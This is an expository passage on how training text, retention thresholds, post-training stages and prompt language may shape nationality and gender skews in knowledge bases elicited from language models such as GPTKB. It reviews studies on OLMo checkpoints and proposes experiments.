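With these numbers, the choice of text accounts for about half of the American lead, and everything after that choice accounts for about an eighth. If Americans made up 40% of the people in the text instead, this last part would be −0.34, and the knowledge base would be less American than the text. So we can't tell whether the model exaggerates or reduces the American lead without knowing the share of Americans in the text.

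The last part also combines the effects of retention, post-training, elicitation and consolidation, which can cancel out. If retention raised the American share from 25% to 40% and post-training lowered it to 31.5%, the result would still be +0.33. This matters for gender too. Gadhia (2026) found in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that each post-training stage of one model made it more likely to describe an invented character as a woman.

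### Counting the people in a text

A corpus baseline is a group's share of the people named in the training text. To build one, a program finds the names in the text, links each name to an entity in a database such as Wikidata, and copies that entity's nationality and gender. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021) describes this procedure for sets of test questions, with people checking the links.

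Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training text. Indexing the text took 16 computers seven days. They had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and then counted exact matches for each entity's name and remaining aliases.

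That filter is sensible for countries but causes problems when counting people. Many people are called Zhang Wei. Counting every match would credit each of them with the mentions of all the others, while dropping the name could leave some with no mentions. A linker that uses the surrounding sentence can do better, though it also makes mistakes. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a linker called DBpedia Spotlight on two training corpora. They could keep only about 14% of their test items, because for the rest the linker never found the entity under the name in question. A zero count may mean that the text lacks the name or that the linker missed it. Discarding the zeros, as they did, is fine for studying recall but would remove obscure people from a demographic count.

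Linking errors can also fall unevenly on countries. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, compared ways of assigning image captions to countries by the places they mention. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it finds:

| Method | Precision, worldwide places | Recall, worldwide places | Precision, ten small economies | Recall, ten small economies |
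|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names against a list | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Older program that tags names | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a place database | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The older tagger found only half as large a fraction of the places in countries such as Botswana and Tajikistan. The test sentences also differed, so the tagger may not account for the whole gap. But if a baseline undercounts people from small countries in the same way, their share of the knowledge base is divided by too small a number, which makes the knowledge base seem to represent them better than it does.

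The program also misses people without a Wikidata entry, because it has nothing to link them to. The fairest comparison leaves these people out of the knowledge base too. This would exclude many people from version 1.5, where only 43% of entities are in Wikidata.

### Documents, copies and weights

A knowledge base lists each person once, so the comparable figure for the training text is the number of different people it names. The number of mentions is also useful because it affects what the model retains, but one long biography can mention its subject thousands of times. Counting the documents that name each person, rather than every mention, limits the effect of such texts.

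Counting words such as "she" or "female" does not show how many women a text describes. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, counts the documents in its training text that contain various gendered words. Female pronouns appear in fewer documents than male ones, which suggests that the text favours men, but the word "female" appears in a larger share of documents than "male", which suggests the opposite. "Female" is probably more common because writers tend to mention gender mainly when it seems noteworthy.

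Copied pages can distort the figures for a whole country. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that Iceland was the most frequent country in CC12M, a collection of image captions, with 10.2% of the captions it could match to a country, compared with 10.0% for the United States. The paper suggests repeated websites or clusters of similar content as possible causes. If the developer trained on all the copies, they belong in a count of what the model saw, but someone studying what people write about should count each page once.

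Developers also repeat some sources during training. According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), they often sample Wikipedia repeatedly, which may give prominent people more exposure. Researchers should therefore multiply the number of mentions in each source by the number of times the model was trained on it. If someone has 10 mentions in Wikipedia and 20 on other websites, and the model was trained on Wikipedia three times and the other websites once, the total is 50 mentions.

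The published files may not represent their sources. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the training text of earlier OLMo models, warns that this text may over- or underrepresent some online communities, and that its Wikipedia pages may lean towards people and events from the global north.

### Frequency thresholds

Even a perfect corpus baseline would not predict the shares in the knowledge base if the model retains facts about some people and not others. A group's share can change even if the same retention rule applies to every nationality and gender. For example, the model might learn only facts that appear often.

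In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models learn facts about invented people when those facts make up different shares of the training text. They generated biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained small models on the mixture and had them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, a model with 70 million parameters got almost nothing right. Above 30%, its accuracy began to rise steadily. In a similar test, a larger model's accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to about 80% when they made up 40%.

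Training for longer barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the small model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. What mattered was how large a share of the text each fact had. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training uses a model's capacity wherever it reduces prediction errors most, and storing a rare fact reduces them less than learning common patterns of web text. In their theory, the frequency a fact needs falls as the model grows:

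threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here *M* is the model's capacity, and *α* describes how quickly its errors on web text fall as capacity grows. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured value, doubling the model's size divides the threshold by about 2.2.

Real facts are less uniform than these biographies, and some are easier to learn than others, so the drop is probably more gradual in practice. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship with model size in three families of existing models, but they used Wikipedia page views instead of each fact's frequency.

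For demographic shares, the important thing is how the mentions are spread within each group. In this invented text, there are 1,000 Swedes and 1,000 Peruvians, but more of the Swedes are famous:

| | Swedes | Peruvians | Peruvian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with 500 mentions | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| People with 20 mentions | 600 | 900 | 60% |
| All people in the text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| All mentions | 212,000 | 68,000 | 24% |
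| People retained by a small model (threshold of 100 mentions) | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| People retained by a large model (threshold of 10 mentions) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The small model applies the same rule to everyone, yet the Peruvian share falls from 50% to 20%. The log ratio is −1.32 when measured against the number of people in the text, but only −0.28 when measured against the number of mentions. The model could look heavily biased or nearly faithful to its text depending on which figure a researcher published, so it would be better to publish both, along with the number of people from each country in each frequency band.

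The example also suggests that larger models should have less skewed shares, because they retain more obscure people. GPT-4.1 is presumably larger than GPT-4o-mini, but the American lead in its knowledge base is almost as large. This is only weak evidence against the threshold explanation, because both crawls stopped early and would have missed many obscure people anyway.

### Retained but not stated

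A fact can also be in the model without appearing in its answers. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LUMOS* using OLMo 2, another model with public training text. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that the text mentions many times and entities that it mentions exactly once. For the rare entities, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 84%, while the model's own answers scored 54%. They conclude that the model encodes many rare facts that it fails to express, though the gap narrows in larger models.

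If so, some people may be missing from a knowledge base because of the prompt. But the 54% is less impressive given that the same models got between 33% and 44% right on questions about events after their training, which they could only guess or work out from clues. The classifier's score also measures something different from the share of correct answers, so the 30-point gap does not mean that another prompt would recover 30% more facts.

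*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes checking whether the relevant documents were missing from the training text or the model had failed to learn what they contained. This distinction is useful to developers because adding more text fixes only the first problem.

### Evidence from models with public training text

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to trace cultural skew to training text, and it covers food and clothing. Li, Goel and colleagues had the model OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, then searched its training text, Dolma, for documents connecting each food or garment with each culture.

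Li and colleagues called an item memorised for a culture if an unusually large share of the documents about that item counted as evidence linking the two. A document counted if it mentioned the item and the culture close enough together for the model to process both at once, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined. If the culture was somewhat less dominant, the item and the culture had to appear within two sentences of each other.

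They classified 46% of the different foods and 26% of the garments as memorised. Cultures with more documents tended to have more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean identical rankings). Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised garments. Most answers, though, were generic items such as chicken or jeans. Memorised foods made up about 4% of responses on average, ranging from 0% for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico.

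These correlations are partly built into the method, because a culture with many documents has more chances to pass a test based on counting documents. Spillover between cultures is harder to explain this way. Items memorised for frequently mentioned cultures often appeared in answers about other cultures. For example, a kimono appeared in an answer about a Korean neighbour. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

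A similar spillover in a knowledge base could lead the model to call an obscure Jamaican singer American. Mistakes like that would raise the American share even if the model retained people from every country equally well. Nobody has tested for this in GPTKB, but a hand check of people labelled American would reveal it.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison for gender and occupation. They took 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 85%. They then generated over 3 million texts about the same occupations with three versions of OLMo-7B. The output of the version without post-training closely matched the Dolma text, but named women slightly less often.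 The percentages for the Dolma text are rough because a gendered word may refer to someone else in the sentence, such as the engineer's wife, but the researchers used the same method for every occupation.

Other studies relate frequency to the recall of single facts. Research from 2023 found that models answer questions about rarely mentioned entities less accurately. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy also varies with the name used in the question. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when they used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy was associated with both the total mentions of an entity and the mentions of the particular name. After they controlled for one, the correlation with the other was no more than 0.15 across their full set of questions, so neither adds much beyond the other. Still, a person whose Arabic or Russian name has four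 English spellings could be harder to recall than someone with the same number of mentions under a single name.

Frequency may also influence an elicited knowledge base through the model's estimate of popularity, because GPTKB's prompt requests more facts about popular subjects. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo 3 models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For people, the ranking had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of mentions in the training text. Groups with more mentions would therefore get longer lists of facts.

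Mozafari and colleagues compared the 200 most mentioned people in their sample with the 200 least mentioned and left out everyone in between, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the 200 least mentioned people, the correlation was only about 0.14. The models can separate famous people from obscure ones, but their ranking of obscure people is only weakly related to how often the text mentions them.

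### The case for an English-centred corpus

For Americans in version 1.5, the total change from Wikidata to the knowledge base is a log ratio of +1.73, but it is not known how much of this comes from the GPT models' training text and how much from everything afterwards. Results from OLMo cannot answer this, because OLMo differs from the GPT models in training text, size and post-training.

There are good reasons to suspect that the training text contributes to an American lead in a model's facts. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, report that about 93% of GPT-3's training data was English. They also compared American and British spellings in six public training corpora, where the American forms made up 73% to 87%. In 21 public datasets for post-training, American spellings and vocabulary made up 76%, so post-training could also reinforce the lead.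 *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that 51.3% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, came from sites hosted in the United States, with India next at 3.4%.

But an American spelling doesn't indicate the nationality of the person in the sentence, and a website hosted in Virginia can be about Brazilian football. Image captions come closer to showing which countries the text is about. Basu and colleagues found that the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions they studied, close to their 47.2% share of nationalities in version 1.5. Language seems to matter a great deal, since South America accounted for 1.8% of the English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones.

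The match could easily be a coincidence. Basu and colleagues looked only at captions with common words such as "house" or "flag", and they measured places rather than people. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* attributes to the United States only 14% to 21% of the captions it could locate in four other large collections. If Americans had a similar share of the people in GPT-4.1's training text, between a third and 70% of the change from Wikidata would have arisen at some stage after the text. Ghosh and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but it could account for all of the change or less than half of it.

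### The missing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that access to training data would show how much of it a model retains and how bias passes from the data to the model's answers. The obvious next step is to elicit a knowledge base from a model whose training text is public and count the people in both the knowledge base and the text. No such comparison exists for nationality or gender.

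OLMo 3 is a good candidate because Mozafari and colleagues have published their code for counting entities in its training text. The experiment could start without a full crawl, by prompting the model directly about people from 50 countries, sorted into four bands by how often they appear in that text. With 200 people per band in each country, that is 40,000 prompts, less than 1% of the 5.8 million names in the first GPTKB run.

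If the model were equally likely to answer correctly about Kenyans and Americans with similar numbers of mentions, frequency would explain most of the difference in retention. If it were more often correct about the Americans, the cause would have to be something else, such as the number of ways a name is spelled or how much each mention reveals.

The same people could then help to separate the other causes. Repeating the prompts on the version of the model without post-training would show what post-training changed, though that version would need worked examples in the prompt because it does not reliably follow instructions. A crawl would show which of the people the model can describe are never reached. Comparing the data before and after merging names would show the effect of consolidation. The part of the equation that mixes these causes would then split into four:

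log(KB / text) = log(retained / text) + log(after post-training / retained) + log(crawled / after post-training) + log(KB / crawled)

The crawl is the riskiest part. Some models never finished even the small crawls on ancient Babylon, and a model that generates many fictitious people would fill the knowledge base with entries that match nothing in the training text. It would be safer to start with a limited topic and count the fictitious people separately.

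A smaller version could use *LMEnt* (2025), which includes models trained on English Wikipedia and an index of every passage that mentions a given Wikidata entity. The index also covers mentions such as "she" or "the president", which simple name matching misses. The models are weak on rare facts, which makes them useful for studying thresholds but a poor guide to GPT-5.1. The method in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) could be used to count facts as well as people, by checking whether both parts of a fact, such as a person and a country, appear in the same sentence.

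These comparisons would only show correlations. People with more mentions also tend to have longer biographies and more links to other famous people, and any of these could make them easier to recall. To isolate the effect of the text, one could train two small models on the same material, except that one model's text would include every biography of a Kenyan twice. If that model's knowledge base had a higher share of Kenyans, by more than the share varies between repeated crawls of one model, the extra text would be the cause.

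## Effects of post-training and prompt language

Nobody outside OpenAI can directly test whether post-training changed the gender balance in GPTKB, because the company has not released the versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 from before that training. Researchers can run the test on a model whose developer publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage of training. If they give two successive checkpoints the same prompts and count the answers the same way, any difference beyond chance comes from the training in between.

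OLMo 3 has four such checkpoints:

- The base model has learned only to predict text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on instructions paired with good responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one better than the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### Invented workers in OLMo 3

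Gadhia prompted all four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model for short stories about a worker. The prompt specified the worker's occupation and whether they had been to university, and left the model to fill in details such as name and gender. The 15 occupations were artist, author, carpenter, chef, doctor, engineer, entrepreneur, gardener, mechanic, nurse, professor, programmer, scientist, secretary and teacher. Gadhia generated 20 stories at each of four temperatures for every combination of occupation, education and checkpoint, for a total of 9,600.

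A second language model classified each main character as male, female or unclear. It gave the right gender for 90.5% of another 9,600 stories whose prompts stated the gender.

A logistic regression then estimated how the odds of a female character changed with each stage, holding occupation, education and temperature constant. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into shares for two imaginary occupations:

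| Checkpoint | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% interval | Women, if 50% in the base model | Women, if 10% in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

On the log scale, 73% of the increase occurred by the end of SFT. The later increases are small compared with the intervals and could be due to chance.

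The base model already made characters female more often than US labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia chose the 15. Post-training widened this gap, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

The differences between occupations remained large. Across the four checkpoints, the odds of a female character were about 53 times as high for nurses as for programmers. The corresponding ratio for nurses and software engineers is 27 in labour statistics and 104 in GPTKB v1.5. Because the regression fits one set of occupation effects to all four checkpoints, it cannot show whether post-training narrowed these differences.

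Gadhia also looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used for SFT. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Neither count explains the increase. The cause could be something the counts do not capture, such as the main characters of stories in the examples. The increase does not show that the developer intended it.

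The result also does not settle whether OpenAI debiased its models. Unlike the gender of an invented carpenter, the gender of a real person such as Marie Curie is a matter of fact. The result suggests that post-training could raise the share of women among people a model makes up, which may matter for version 1 because it contains many hallucinations. It does not show whether post-training makes a model state the gender of real women more often than that of real men.

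The same post-training stage can also affect models differently. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that DPO gave one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model a strong preference for harmless options but had almost no effect on a sibling model. The first model's DPO used ranked chat responses, and the second's used ranked reasoning. A finding about DPO in OLMo may therefore not apply to a GPT model trained on different preferences.

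### Bias scores during pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) tracks bias across more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. Most of its results come from pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

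In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was also learning basic language skills. After that it changed little, even during post-training. Preferences for the stereotype tended to be stronger where the training text favoured the stereotyped wording.

This is compatible with the growing number of women in OLMo 3's stories, because a bias score does not measure the share of women. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" 55% of the time and "he" 45%. If post-training changes these figures to 95% and 5%, the share of women rises by 40 points, but the score stays the same because the model still favours the stereotype. A change from 51% to 49% would flip the result for that pair but hardly affect the share. The score also does not measure which people a model would name, so it cannot be converted into a representation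 ratio.

The two studies are compatible if post-training changes the level of models' answers but keeps the order of the groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found this pattern in a different measure, the level of expertise in models' responses to prompts mentioning different demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally raised that level but left the groups in much the same order. If the same happens in a knowledge base, post-training would change composition bias more than association bias.

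Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in the random seed used for training. The models' overall scores were similar, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, based on 72 pairs, varied by 19 percentage points. Some differences between separately trained models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, could therefore be due to chance in training. Comparing successive checkpoints from one training run avoids this problem.

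### Why base models need different prompts

A base model given the prompt "List facts about Marie Curie" might continue with more exam questions instead of answering. The usual solution is to begin the prompt with a few worked examples, so that the most likely continuation is another answer in the same format.

Gadhia instead gave the base model the opening of a story, ending in words such as "The carpenter is", and instructed the other checkpoints to write a story. The step from the base model to SFT therefore changed both the training and the prompt, and it had the largest effect. From SFT to RLVR, with identical prompts, the odds of a female character rose by a factor of only 1.36.

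Worked examples can also bias the comparison between checkpoints. If every example in a GPTKB-style prompt lists a gender, the base model will probably list one for nearly everyone, and how often it states a gender will depend more on the examples than on its training. It would be safer to give every checkpoint the same examples and to test several sets, some with gender and some without.

Even with identical prompts, a base model may give too few usable answers for a fair comparison with its tuned version. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) asked models to recommend jobs for people from 25 countries, using four sets of pronouns. In English, the base version of Llama 3 produced 7,837 jobs and the instruction-tuned version 281,124. The paper reports much less country and gender bias in the tuned version. But with 22 job categories,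 the base model averaged fewer than four jobs per combination of country, pronoun and category, compared with 128 for the tuned model. Small counts are often uneven by chance, which can look like bias, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much tuning reduces bias.

Failed answers can also hide bias. When Yahia and colleagues gave early checkpoints multiple-choice questions, many responses were invalid even with five worked examples, and the smaller models favoured particular answer letters. Because the stereotyped answers were spread evenly across the letters, this preference pushed the bias scores towards zero.

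A third run can separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. Suppose women make up 40% of the people named by a base model with a completion prompt, 48% with the tuned model and the same prompt, and 60% with the tuned model and an instruction. Training then accounts for 8 percentage points of the difference and the change of prompt for 12. This works only if the tuned model still gives sensible answers to the completion prompt.

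### American answers in other languages

The prompt's language can also change the answers, as it did in Giordano and Razniewski's small crawls. Another study tested which country a model assumes when the prompt does not name one.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions, such as what the legal drinking age is, to 32 models in 12 languages. They collected the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. Their measure of US bias is:

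US bias = observed share of American answers − expected share

The observed share is the fraction of responses that include the American answer. The expected share allows for coincidences. For example, the drinking age in Indonesia is listed as 21, as in the United States, so "21" may be the correct answer to an Indonesian question.

Across the 11 languages other than English, the observed share averaged 50% and the expected share 26%, a US bias of 24 points. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one.

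Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of the same models, using identical prompts with three simple examples, such as arithmetic questions. US bias was higher in the tuned versions of every model family. However, the tuned models also gave more answers per question, and a response counts fully towards US bias if it includes the American answer, even if it also lists answers for other countries. The increase in answers per question had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias.

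The tuned models may therefore have become more likely to give extra answers, not more inclined towards American ones. Still, the extra answer was very often the American one. Dividing the number of American answers by the total number of answers would separate the two effects.

Models still default to American answers to some extent when the prompt names the country. Among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly with the country named, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes.

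For languages that several countries share, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated a ratio similar to the representation ratio, comparing how often each country's answers appeared with how often they should have. This ratio increased with the logarithm of the number of speakers in the country:

ratio = constant + 0.19 × log₁₀(population)

Going from 1 million speakers to 10 million adds 0.19, and so does going from 10 million to 100 million. The logarithm of population explained 41% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for population itself. Larger countries therefore get more attention, but much less than in proportion to their size.

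If the number of people in a knowledge base followed a similar curve, the most populous countries would have the fewest entries per head. That would fit the low ratios for India and China in GPTKB v1.5, but not the high ratio for the United States. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, and a country's wealth or the amount of text about it might predict the ratio better than population does. The test also covered facts such as phone codes and voltage, not people.

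### Names in Persian and English

Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to name a person given only a field of study, profession, favourite colour or sport. They ran each of 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and in English, then used name databases to classify the names by gender. Persian prompts produced more male names than English ones. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no female names for engineering or business when prompted in Persian.

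They conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but their index of skew is higher in English for three of the four models. The index averages |2*p* − 1| over the categories, where *p* is the share of female names in a category, so 0 means parity in every category and 1 means every category has only one gender.

Both results can be true. Suppose that in Persian, none of the engineers' names and 40% of the nurses' names are female, while in English, none of the engineers' names and all of the nurses' names are. The Persian names are then 20% female overall, with an index of 0.6, and the English names are 50% female overall, with an index of 1. Persian has the greater composition bias, but English has the stronger association between gender and occupation.

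The difference may not be due to language alone, because the study used Persian prompts for Persian names and English prompts for English names. Asking for both kinds of name in both languages would separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the names' culture. Classification was also harder in Persian, where the two databases disagreed on 13% of names, compared with 3% in English.

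### Direct questions and generated stories

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same questions. The answer scale ran from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). For the five general-purpose models, the correlation between the model's answers and the local survey averaged 0.81.

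The models also wrote scripts and other media in response to prompts that specified, for example, a Kenyan person working as a doctor but didn't mention gender. A script scored −2 if its main character was male, +2 if female, and 0 if it had no clear single character. The average score was 0.72 lower than for the direct questions. In the general-purpose models, the estimated male share rose from 44% to 66% overall, and from 16% to 79% for cooks.

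The shift towards men also depended on the language:

| Country | Shift with English prompts | Shift with local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | – |
| India | 0.23 | 1.36 (Hindi) |
| Kenya | 0.37 | 0.64 (Swahili) |
| Nigeria | 0.30 | 1.27 (Yoruba), 0.39 (Hausa) |

The English figures for India, Kenya and Nigeria are not statistically significant, so an English-only test would have missed most of the effect. The Hausa figure is not statistically significant either.

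Translation may explain some of this pattern. In Kazemi and colleagues' example Hindi prompt, the word for "person" and the verb are both grammatically masculine. The Hausa example asks for several Nigerians rather than one, which makes a neutral score more likely. But Yoruba and Swahili have no masculine or feminine grammatical gender, so grammar cannot explain the shift in those languages.

The scoring also differs between the two tasks, since "most often men" scores −1 and a male character scores −2. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced both scales to three values, about three quarters of the shift remained. A model could also exaggerate a small majority by choosing the more likely gender every time. That would explain a shift towards men in jobs the model already describes as male, but not the shift for cooks, whom the model described as mostly women when asked directly.

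The form of the question or an added instruction can change the measured bias even when the model stays the same. For example, when the prompt included a request for balanced representation, the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22.

Some results hold across different ways of eliciting answers. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had models answer surveys as people with two traits, such as being Black and Republican. One trait alone explained the errors better than both together in 75% to 83% of cases, whether the researchers asked for a whole group's answers, simulated one person at a time or used the answer probabilities.

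The form of the prompt matters for a knowledge base even if every triple is true. Hu and colleagues say that a better prompt may exist, so GPTKB gives a lower bound on the model's knowledge. This reasoning holds for the number of facts but not for the female-to-male ratio, which a better prompt could raise or lower by revealing more women or more men.

Post-training may increase this dependence on the prompt. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave the four OLMo 3 checkpoints 4,442 requests for a random choice, such as a butterfly or a number. They repeated each request 30 times, then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the favourite answer usually stayed the same in these situations, and shallow otherwise.

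| Checkpoint | Requests with a deep preference | Requests with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Almost all of the increase was in shallow preferences, which depended on the wording. The base model again had a different prompt format, but shallow preferences also increased between SFT and RLVR, which used the same format. If this also applies to facts about people, a single prompt is a less reliable guide to a post-trained model than to its base model.

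### A factorial design

A factorial design tests every combination of the possible causes. For gender, it could combine the four OLMo 3 checkpoints with four prompt languages and three forms of elicitation: GPTKB's open list of facts, a direct question about the person's gender, and a short biography. Each of the 48 combinations would cover the same 1,000 real people, 300 women and 700 men, with five wordings per prompt. This would produce 240,000 answers.

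Because the true share of women is 30%, any other share among the stated genders must come from the model's answers. The design would also show how often the model states a gender for women and for men. Using the same people in every language avoids the problem with the Persian names, and native speakers should check each translation for grammatical gender and number. A fixed list of people cannot show whom a model would name unprompted, so measuring nationality and composition requires a second task, such as asking the model to name 20 chemists.

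Different results would support different causes:

| Result | Cause it would support |
|---|---|
| The skew is present in the base model and stays similar in every language and form | Pretraining |
| The skew appears after one later stage, in every language and form | The training data or method of that stage |
| The skew differs between languages at every stage | Text in those languages, or the translations |
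| The skew differs between forms at every stage | Elicitation |

The causes may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose the base model lists gender equally often for women and men, but the tuned model lists it for 43% of women and 13% of men. When asked directly, both models give everyone's gender correctly. The shares of women among the stated genders are then:

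| | Direct question | Open list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 30% |
| Tuned model | 30% | 59% |

Post-training raises the share by 29 points with the open list but has no effect with the direct question. The average effect, 14.5 points, describes neither case. The 29-point increase requires both post-training and the open list, so it can't be divided between them. If we start from the base model with the direct question, making either change alone has no effect, so whichever change comes second seems to account for the whole increase.

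All three causes may also interact. If post-training used mostly English examples, it might change how often the model lists gender in English but not in Hindi. The effect would then appear only in the tuned model, with English prompts and an open list. Averaging over languages would make it look smaller.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than making a simple comparison. If a model states the gender of all 1,000 people, a share near 30% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. An interaction combines four such shares, which doubles the margin to about 5.7 points if they are independent. The margin would be wider still if the model stated gender for fewer people.

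Outsiders can vary only the language and form of the prompts they give GPT-4.1. They could test whether the open list produces the female majority in version 1.5, but not whether post-training made the model answer that way.
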